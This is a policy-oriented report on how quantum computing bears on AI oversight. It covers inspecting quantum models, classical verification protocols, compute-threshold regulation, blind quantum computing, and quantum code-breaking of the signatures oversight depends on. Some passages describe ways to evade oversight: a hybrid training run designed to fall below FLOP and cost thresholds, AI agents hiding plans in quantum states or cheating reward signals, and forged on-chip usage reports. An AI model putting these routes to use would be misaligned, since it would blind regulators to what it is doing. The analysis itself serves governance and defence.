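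According to *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026), existing tools can check that a circuit still performs the intended computation after a compiler has rewritten it for a particular machine. These checks are less reliable for circuits that contain T gates and are too large to simulate exactly. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Heras and Zhang (2026) report that Google's Gemini 4 agents wrote quantum programs and proved them correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The proofs also cover the computing resources each program needs, and they work for programs too large for any current computer to test. An inspector could require such a proof before allowing a program to run, but the proof would not show that the machine ran that program.

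A model is hard to inspect when its working state stays quantum, as in Rattew and colleagues' design, which runs several network layers without a readout. Gil-Fuster, Naujoks and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning*, point out that storing even part of the intermediate information destroys the computation. Researchers can record the signals between layers of a classical network, change one, and see how the answer changes, but each time they inspect this kind of quantum model partway through, they have to start a new run.

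Rerunning the circuit solves part of the problem. An inspector can stop it after the first layer and measure, then rerun it and stop after the second, and so on. If the circuit makes no measurements with random outcomes along the way, each rerun passes through the same states as the original. A quantum language model that measures after every token would leave a classical record of its text, so an investigator could restart it from any point. Rerunning is harder with oracle sketching, which discards each data sample after use, so someone would have to save the whole stream of samples.

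Small circuits allow a more complete inspection because a classical computer can simulate them and store every amplitude. At 16 bytes per amplitude, thirty qubits need about 17 gigabytes of memory, and fifty need about 18 million gigabytes. Choosing a type of circuit that is easier to inspect may not help much with large models. Gil-Fuster and colleagues warn that this choice, like the remedies for barren plateaus, can make a circuit easy to simulate classically.

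Losing complete access to a network's internal state would hurt oversight less than it might seem, because people barely understand classical networks even with that access. But complete access lets researchers keep improving their methods on the same network, whereas the limits on reading a quantum state come from physics and won't go away with better tools.

### Looking inside small quantum models

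*Entanglement as Memory* (Roll, 2026) is the first study of how trained quantum language models work internally. The models are far simpler than ordinary language models, with one or two qubits, between 3 and 24 adjustable numbers, and a vocabulary of three symbols. Each text starts with A or B and continues with copies of a filler symbol, and the model has to identify the starting letter. Roll trained the models on 16 texts with up to three fillers and tested them on 200 texts with up to twenty.

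A single qubit's state can be drawn as a point on a sphere. The successful one-qubit model put A in the northern half and B in the southern half. Each filler mostly turned the point around the north-south axis without moving it across the equator. A classical model that rotates an arrow learned the same solution and trained 13 times faster.

The two-qubit model had an entangling gate and used a different method, in which the amount of entanglement indicated the letter. Removing the gate lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, though the drop varied a lot between training runs. When Roll replaced the entangling gate with one that swaps the qubits without entangling them, the model went back to the method with the two halves of the sphere. Roll also transplanted the state from an A text into a B text, and the model then answered A. This last test provides little evidence about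 entanglement, since the state is the model's entire memory and replacing it was bound to change the answer.

On IBM's hardware, the one-qubit model answered correctly every time, but the two-qubit model was right only 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Roll concludes that the entanglement method doesn't work on current machines because of their noise. However, a two-qubit version without entanglement scored 41%, so the test can't show that entanglement caused the errors. A classical network with the same number of parameters solved the task, and Roll does not claim a quantum advantage.

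*Entanglement as Memory* shows that researchers can work out how a quantum model stores information when they can see its whole state. At two qubits that state has only four amplitudes, so the result is little evidence that they could do the same for models too large to simulate.

Gasparini and Iacopetta (2026), in *Watching Quantum Models Think*, inspected a larger model on real hardware. Their quantum version of a transformer block has 12 qubits, three for each of four positions in a text. They calculated how strongly two positions A and B are correlated using the mutual information

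I(A:B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)

where S measures the uncertainty about the qubits in brackets. In one task, the first symbol tells the model which of the other three to copy. Gasparini and Iacopetta stopped the circuit at each layer boundary and measured it, as the rerun method suggests. On IBM's chip, 1% of the final mutual information was present after the input had been loaded and 83% after the first layer.

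In a simulation of a differently configured version, only about 5% was present after the first layer. Gasparini and Iacopetta describe the two results as having the same shape, but a different layer contributed most in each. A control task raises another doubt. The model only had to repeat each symbol in place, which required no communication between positions, yet the positions shared as much mutual information as in the copying task. Gasparini and Iacopetta attribute this to how they restricted the readout, but an inspector who didn't know the task could easily have mistaken the shared information for communication. The researchers also withhold the gate-level design as their company's intellectual property, so an outside inspector couldn't rerun the circuit without their help.

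Explanations can be exact for simpler models. Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026), in *Seeing Why*, studied image classifiers that load a picture as amplitudes and process it linearly until the final measurement. In such a model, the probability of each class is a sum of products of two amplitudes. Each pixel's contribution can then be calculated so that the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the class's probability and the probability it would have without any information about the picture. (The amplitudes are shifted and rescaled versions of the raw pixels, so the explanation applies to those.)

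A map of g × g blocks takes 1 + 2g² runs, or 9 for a 2 × 2 map and 2,049 for every pixel of a 32 × 32 picture. On an IBM chip, 2 × 2 maps of 30 pictures had a correlation of 0.88 with the exact maps, although the classifier got only 37.7% of 300 pictures right, against 10% for guessing. Even so, the maps revealed a real flaw: a model was relying on a dark frame around the pictures of one class. The method doesn't extend to models with trained classical networks before or after the circuit.

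More general methods require more computation. One of them calculates Shapley values, which measure how much each gate contributes across all combinations of gates switched on or off. Twenty gates have about a million combinations. *QuXAI* (2025) describes the amount of computation required as a continuing concern, although researchers are developing quantum algorithms to reduce it.

### How a classical computer can check a quantum one

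Many quantum computations have no check as simple as multiplying two factors. In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether a classical computer could verify any efficient quantum computation just by exchanging messages with the machine that ran it. Mahadev (2018) proved in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* that it can, under one cryptographic assumption. In the protocol, the classical computer is called the verifier and the quantum computer the prover.

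The verifier first takes a question with a yes-or-no answer and uses the original circuit to derive a formula for the energy of a group of qubits. If the answer is yes, some state of these qubits has low energy, and if it is no, every state has a higher energy. The prover therefore has to produce a low-energy state to show that the answer is yes. Estimating the energy only requires measuring each qubit either directly or after a Hadamard gate.

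The verifier has no quantum hardware, so the prover has to make the measurements, and a dishonest operator could invent the results. To prevent this, Mahadev uses functions in which exactly two inputs, x₀ and x₁, give the same output y. Anyone can calculate the function, but finding both inputs for a given y is infeasible without a secret key that only the verifier has. The two sides exchange four messages:

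1. The verifier sends the prover a function for each qubit. If it wants a qubit measured after a Hadamard gate, it sends a function of this two-to-one kind. For a direct measurement it sends a one-to-one function. The prover can't tell them apart.
2. The prover applies the functions to its state and sends back the outputs. With a two-to-one function, a qubit α₀|0⟩ + α₁|1⟩ becomes α₀|0⟩|x₀⟩ + α₁|1⟩|x₁⟩, and the prover sends y. This commits it to a state.
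3. The verifier chooses at random between a test and a real measurement.
4. In a test, the prover measures its qubits directly and returns an input for each y, which the verifier checks. In a real measurement, the prover applies Hadamard gates before measuring, and the verifier decodes the results with its secret key. For the qubits with one-to-one functions, the key reveals the result of the direct measurement from y alone.

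The prover must send y before it knows which request will follow. A test requires one valid input, while an honest answer to the other request requires a superposition of both valid inputs. A cheating prover can't calculate both inputs, so it can't reliably pass both kinds of round. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019) puts the chance that a false claim is accepted in one run at no more than 3/4. The chance that it is accepted in fifty runs in a row is less than one in a million.

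The cryptographic assumption is that quantum computers can't efficiently solve the learning with errors problem, which is to find a hidden list of numbers from many linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Without the errors, standard algebra would be enough to solve the equations. Cryptographers base some of the new encryption standards on closely related problems because they expect those problems to withstand quantum computers, but nobody has proved that they will.

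Checking also takes a lot of computation. In Mahadev's protocol, the total work grows with the cube of the number of gates, according to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (Holler and Natarajan, 2026). Verifying just 1,000 gates would therefore take about a billion operations, the most Blue Jay could run, even before counting those needed for the cryptography. Holler and Natarajan's protocol, published in September 2026, uses the same cryptographic assumption, but its work grows almost in proportion to the number of gates. If its other resource requirements are reasonable, checking a computation could become practical for anyone with the resources to run it. Those requirements depend on the level of security and could still be large. The number of messages also grows with the number of T gates that have to run one after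 another.

Progress has been fast by the standards of the field. Holler and Natarajan list a 2013 protocol that used two entangled quantum computers that couldn't communicate with each other. It needed no cryptographic assumption, but the resources it required grew with at least the 8,192nd power of the number of gates. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) removed the back-and-forth from Mahadev's protocol, apart from an initial setup, and made the chance of error negligible.

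Nobody knows whether a classical computer can check a single quantum computer's work in general without a cryptographic assumption. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Mantri, 2026) constructs a problem for which it can, but in a theoretical setting where both sides can consult a special lookup table. A verifier that can prepare or measure a few qubits itself doesn't need the assumption. This approach might suit a regulator better than ordinary customers, since a regulator could afford a small quantum device.

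Mahadev's theorem covers yes-or-no questions, but a language model produces its text by random sampling. Checking such a model would require either a protocol extended to cover sampling or a question with a definite answer, such as whether the model gives a particular reply more than half the time.

### Why a correct computation is not a safe model

Mahadev's protocol can show that the answer matches the circuit, but not that the circuit implements a model anyone should use. A verified quantum computer can run a harmful model, just as a GPU that multiplies every matrix correctly can run a harmful language model.

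To establish that a model is safe, an overseer needs a precise description of safe behaviour and a way to check the model against it. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a tool for checking quantum models trained to choose actions. It accounts for random measurement results and hardware noise. It could check, for example, that a simulated robot enters a forbidden area in fewer than one run in a thousand. The check works only if somebody has defined the forbidden area and described how the robot's world behaves.

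Nobody has an equally precise description of harmless behaviour for a general language model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a complete guarantee only under specified assumptions, and that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. That limit already applies to classical AI, and a quantum computer would make it worse only if the model's working state became quantum.

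### Quantum tools for overseers

Overseers could also use quantum computers. Sevilla and Moreno consider the case where the overseer has one and the AI does not. The overseer could then quickly run some checks that would take the AI exponentially long. It might also use the quantum computer to make the AI's reward signal harder to predict, and so harder to cheat. Sevilla and Moreno are unsure whether anyone could reliably keep a capable AI away from quantum computers for long enough.

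The most concrete proposals are for formally verifying classical networks. A typical task is to prove that no small change to a picture can change the network's answer. In a common type of network, each neuron passes on positive sums and outputs zero for negative ones, so it is either on or off. If small changes to the picture could switch 100 of the neurons on or off, there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns to consider, or about 10³⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

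Grover's algorithm would reduce 2¹⁰⁰ patterns to about 9×10¹⁴ checks, which would take 28,000 years even at an optimistic one millisecond per check. Classical verifiers avoid checking most patterns by ruling out whole groups at once, so they are much faster than a brute-force search. The overseer therefore faces the same crossover problem as a developer who wants to use quantum search.

*Quantum Robustness Verification* (2022) proposed having a quantum computer or annealer handle the on-or-off choices while a classical program added constraints to narrow them down. The researchers believed this was the first use of quantum computers to certify neural networks, but called it a proof of concept because the hardware couldn't compete with classical solvers. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) continues in this direction with annealers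 and similar machines. It argues that classical verifiers run into severe bottlenecks as networks get deeper and wider. Better verifiers are needed, but those bottlenecks don't show that the new machines will provide them.

Quantum annealers might also help explain classical networks. In *Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection*, Venturelli, Costa and colleagues (2026) used annealing to choose the internal feature maps that best account for a network's classification of an image. They report that their explanations separated the classes better than those from two standard classical methods. The comparison did not test speed, and a classical optimiser could attempt the same selection.

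If quantum verification became useful, overseers might not need their own quantum computers. A regulator could rent one from an operator it didn't trust and check the answer with Mahadev's protocol or a successor. It would have to pay for this checking as well as the verification, so Holler and Natarajan's reduction in overhead could matter as much to regulators as a faster search.

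## Monitoring who is building advanced AI

An inspector can examine an AI system only after learning that it exists. Regulators find out who is building the most advanced systems mainly by tracking computing power, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that AI chips use. Quantum computers use operations called gates, which are not FLOP, so regulators could miss a developer who moved much of a training run to a quantum computer.

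### How regulators use computing power

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls this figure the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and says the threshold is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

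President Biden had used the same number in a 2023 executive order. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, the order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations a second would reach the training threshold in about 12 days. The order also covered cloud services that foreign customers used for such runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and states have since written the 10²⁶ threshold into law.

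Export controls on AI chips provide a second signal, because sellers have to keep records of who receives the chips. Researchers have also proposed building monitoring into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists 20 such mechanisms and rates them from deployable today to speculative.

### Are quantum computers easier to track than chips?

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can monitor computing power because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Data, algorithms and talent are harder to monitor in most of these respects. Quantum computers share some of these four properties.

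Quantum computers are harder to detect from outside than large AI clusters. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Today's quantum computers typically draw tens of kilowatts. A future machine with tens of thousands of atomic qubits might fit in an ordinary laboratory building, where satellites would not pick it out. A superconducting machine with a million qubits would need far more cooling and be easier to notice.

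Excludability carries over almost unchanged. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and so can the owner of a quantum computer.

A regulator can measure conventional computing power by counting chips and adding up their speeds, but the number of physical qubits indicates little about what a quantum computer can do. Published designs for breaking the same encryption key require anywhere from about 13,000 to nearly a million physical qubits. Multiplying the number of logical qubits by the number of resource-intensive logical gates gives a better measure. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this product the volume of a run and use it to work out how low the error rate must be. Regulators could adopt it as a counterpart to FLOP, but they would have as much trouble choosing a threshold as Kop's proposed agency would.

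The supply chain for AI chips has extreme bottlenecks. For example, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Quantum computing has no single bottleneck like this, but most of the few organisations that could build a large quantum computer publicise their progress because they need investors and customers.

Large quantum computers look easier to count than AI chips for as long as they remain rare. A register of every machine with more than 100 logical qubits would be very short today, while Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. But registration would depend on builders declaring their machines, because a hidden one would give off few signs. The register also wouldn't show what each machine was doing. Sastry and colleagues note the same problem with data centres, whose owners would have to report on their customers' workloads.

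### A training run that falls below the threshold

Suppose a training run would take 2×10²⁶ FLOP on GPUs, and a quantum computer does 70% of that work using 10¹² logical gates, which no known method can do. The GPUs would then perform 6×10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold but six times the European one. To bring the GPU total below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the quantum computer would have to do more than 95% of the work.

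Counting each gate as one operation would make no difference, because 10¹² is a hundred-trillionth of 10²⁶. A regulator could instead count the operations a classical computer would need for the same job, but that number depends on the classical method. Updating every amplitude of a 70-qubit circuit with 2,400 gates, about the size of IBM's record calculation, would take roughly 3×10²⁴ operations. The eight GPUs that reproduced such a calculation in 15 minutes performed only about 7×10¹⁸ operations, at 10¹⁵ a second each.

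A rule based on cost would work better. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. A rule with only the cost condition could cover the hybrid run. If a GPU performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the remaining 6×10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $83 million. Adding $50 million for the quantum computer, roughly a year's use at the price IBM charged in 2025, brings the total to $133 million. But if the quantum part cost only $5 million, the total would be $88 million and the run would fall below the threshold. A cost threshold therefore fails when the speedup is cheap, which is when the speedup would matter most.

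A rule based on capability would still cover that case. The EU AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as posing a systemic risk whatever its FLOP count, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. But a model's capabilities can be tested only after training, whereas a developer can estimate its FLOP in advance.

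Ordinary progress in algorithms already causes the same problem. Removing 70% of the GPU work is a 3.3-fold saving, which algorithms improving threefold a year would achieve in about 13 months. Sastry and colleagues warn that thresholds will have to change for this reason, and that an unforeseen method could greatly improve a system with little computing power. A quantum speedup would be another such method, and regulators who update their thresholds regularly would be partly prepared for it.

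### Blind quantum computing

Cloud providers can help regulators because they know who their customers are and can often tell what sort of work they run. Blind quantum computing would remove much of the second kind of knowledge. Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi published the best-known protocol in 2009. It works as follows:

1. The client prepares single qubits in the state (|0⟩ + e^(iθ)|1⟩)/√2 and sends them to the operator, usually as particles of light. For each qubit it picks θ at random from the eight multiples of π/4 and keeps it secret.
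2. The operator entangles the qubits in a standard grid, which is the same for every program of a given size.
3. The client's program requires each qubit to be measured at some angle φ. The client tells the operator to measure at δ = φ + θ + πr instead, where r is a secret random bit.
4. The operator reports the result. The client flips it if r is 1, and uses it to choose the later angles.

Because θ is equally likely to be any of the eight angles, δ is too, regardless of which angle the program needs. The operator learns nothing about the program or the data except the size of the grid, which limits how long the computation can be. This guarantee holds even against an operator with unlimited computing power. In verifiable versions, the client also hides test qubits or test runs among the real ones to check that the operator is following instructions.

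The client needs a device that prepares single qubits and a link to send them, but no quantum computer. Huizing Lemstra and Propp cite a 2012 four-photon experiment by Stefanie Barz and colleagues as evidence that simple states of light may be enough. In 2024, researchers at Oxford ran a verifiable version on a small trapped-ion machine, with a client that only had to measure photons. In theory, a client could do without quantum equipment by relying on the kind of cryptographic assumption behind Mahadev's verification protocol.

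Larger computations would need a very fast link. In the 2009 protocol, each gate uses up roughly ten of the client's qubits, so a billion gates would use about 10¹⁰. At an assumed rate of a million qubits a second, sending them would take just under three hours. If error correction multiplied the number of qubits by 300, sending them would take about five weeks. Links between today's quantum computers are much slower than a million qubits a second.

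A provider asked to know its customers could still record who paid, how long the job ran and its maximum possible size, but not whether it simulated a drug or trained an AI model. Huizing Lemstra and Propp ask how regulators could oversee training if the model, the data and the procedure are all hidden. They propose that regulators check guarantees built into the protocol instead of inspecting the computation. But like Mahadev's protocol, the existing checks only show that the operator followed the client's instructions, not that the instructions were legal.

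Huizing Lemstra and Propp also describe blindness as neither optional nor reversible, which seems too strong. The client knows the whole program, so a regulator can require the client to disclose it. The regulator can't check the disclosure against the operator's log, because some choice of secret angles would make the log fit almost any program of the same size. The client would therefore have to deposit the angles with a trusted third party, or commit to them cryptographically, before the run. A provider could also offer blind computing only to licensed customers.

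For the foreseeable future, blind computing would hide only a small part of an AI developer's work, because the classical part of a hybrid training run would stay on GPUs, which the provider can still meter. Sevilla and Moreno note that AI agents trying to hide their plans might find ordinary encryption easier than a quantum state, but that using a quantum state is less suspicious because a quantum computer has to use such states anyway. A customer who asks for blind computing would also have an innocent explanation, since companies have good reasons to protect their data.

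### Forged signatures and stolen keys

Quantum computers could also weaken oversight without running any AI, by breaking the cryptography it depends on. A common type of key pair consists of a secret number d and a public point Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and dG is the sum of d copies of G. Calculating Q from d is easy, but no classical computer can find d from Q in a reasonable time.

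Shor's algorithm puts two numbers, a and b, into superposition and calculates

aG − bQ = (a − bd)G

The result stays the same whenever b goes up by 1 and a goes up by d. A quantum Fourier transform picks out this repetition, and a classical computer then works out d from the measurements. Anyone who has d can sign messages as the key's owner.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) says that such keys protect, among other things, software and firmware updates, the check that a computer starts with genuine software, web traffic, and administrators' access to cloud servers. AI developers and the people who oversee them use all of these.

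Encrypted model weights on a disk are fairly safe, because developers normally use symmetric ciphers for storage and Shor's algorithm doesn't break those. Weights are more exposed when developers send them between data centres, because the two ends typically agree on an encryption key using a method that Shor's algorithm breaks. An attacker could record the traffic now and decrypt it later, but a model recorded in 2026 and decrypted in 2033 would be seven years out of date. Stolen administrator credentials would be worse, because they could give access to the current model.

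With on-chip reporting, a chip would sign its usage reports with a built-in key so that a regulator could tell they were genuine. Anyone able to forge the signature could submit false reports, and a firmware update with a forged signature might switch the reporting off.

### How large a code-breaking machine has to be

Preskill's reported drop from 20 million physical qubits to under a million comes from Gidney (2025), *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*. The newer estimate is for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, another widely used type. It assumes the same hardware as the 2019 estimate by Gidney and Martin Ekerå, but the attack would take up to a week instead of eight hours. Gidney replaced arithmetic on one enormous number with arithmetic on its remainders after division by thousands of small primes, which cut the logical qubits needed from about 6,200 to 1,400. He also stored idle logical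 qubits more densely and used magic state cultivation to save space.

The 2026 estimates are much lower again, mostly because they assume different hardware and codes. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) describes a design that breaks the same key with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use movable atoms and a code that packs 1,480 logical qubits into 5,278 physical ones. That is fewer than four physical qubits per logical qubit, while the usual codes need hundreds. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use superconducting qubits that rarely flip between 0 and 1, so the machine mainly has to correct phase errors.

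| Estimate | Type of key | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney | RSA, 2,048 bits | under 1 million | under a week |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA, 2,048 bits | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA, 2,048 bits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Babbush and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | under 500,000 | minutes |
| Cain and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | about 26,000 | about 10 days |
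| Pappalardo and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 29,588 | about an hour |

The lowest figures need the most caution. Most of Pappalardo's co-authors work for Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits, and Cain's team is tied to Oratomic, a company working on atomic qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need 22,593 cat qubits if each went about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured, and about 45,000 if each went an hour. Cain and colleagues assume that each round of error checking takes a millisecond, but in recent experiments it took several milliseconds. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but have not yet computed with them, and the largest fault-tolerant experiments used about 500 atoms.

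No existing machine comes close to breaking these keys. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts 2026 hardware at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and demonstrated logical qubits at a few tens to about a hundred.

Secrecy has done little to slow the decline in the estimates. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers, and published only a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. Within about three months, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) presented circuits of similar size. AI is now helping to lower the estimates too. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for better circuits, and reduced the expected number of Toffoli gates needed to factor an RSA-2048 key to 978 million, on 2,433 logical qubits. They did not estimate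 what physical machine this would require.

### Code-breaking is nearer than faster training

Guang and colleagues' baseline is a recent design that breaks an elliptic-curve key with 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million Toffoli gates. At seven T gates per Toffoli, that is about 275 million T gates, so IBM's planned billion-gate Blue Jay could easily run it. By contrast, Wolf and colleagues' training run would need 700 million times as many gates as Blue Jay is planned to run. Code-breaking needs little data loading or readout because the public key is short and the answer is a single 256-bit number.

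Attackers might be able to use a slightly less reliable machine if they split the attack into shorter runs. Guang and colleagues show how to divide it into 102 runs, each using 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. The largest run has about a quarter of the baseline attack's volume, but all the runs together have nearly nine times that baseline. They also prove that, within their resource limits, splitting the usual type of attack into runs fixed in advance can shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86. The rest of their gain comes from more efficient arithmetic, so attackers can't keep dividing the work until it fits on a small machine.

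This route to weaker oversight therefore looks nearer than any training speedup, perhaps by more than a decade. It would not involve quantum-accelerated AI, but a developer who wanted to exploit it would need access to one of the first large quantum computers. A government is a more likely first user than an AI company. This route is also the only one with a remedy that people can already install.

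### What migration solves

Post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers, replaces the vulnerable keys with ones based on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US standards agency NIST adopted its first three post-quantum standards in 2024, and Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum key exchange. This protects new traffic, including any model weights sent over such connections, from being decrypted later by someone who records it now, but it can't protect traffic that somebody has already recorded.

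Signatures have moved more slowly than key exchange. An executive order of June 22, 2026, gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to change the key exchange in their most important systems and until the end of 2031 to change the signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*. Three days later, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reported that agencies must migrate in phases and submit their plans. In October, NIST added guidance on prioritising the most sensitive systems (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

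These deadlines fall about two years before the earliest date for Blue Jay, which leaves little margin if one of the smaller designs works sooner. They may also not apply to many AI developers. Mondaq's *The Next Frontier Of Quantum Innovation* notes that the order covers some government contractors without defining which, and sets no deadline for other operators of critical infrastructure. The EU's roadmap, however, expects critical infrastructure to finish by 2030, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*.

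The new methods could have weaknesses of their own. According to Techzine, two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for standardisation, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. SIKE never became a standard, and the methods that did have survived years of attempts to break them. Developers can reduce the risk by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

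Hardware is the hardest part to migrate. A chip sold in 2027 might still be running in 2033, and if the factory permanently built in an elliptic-curve key, no software update can replace that key. On-chip reporting is still mostly a proposal, so its designers can avoid this problem by using post-quantum signatures from the start.
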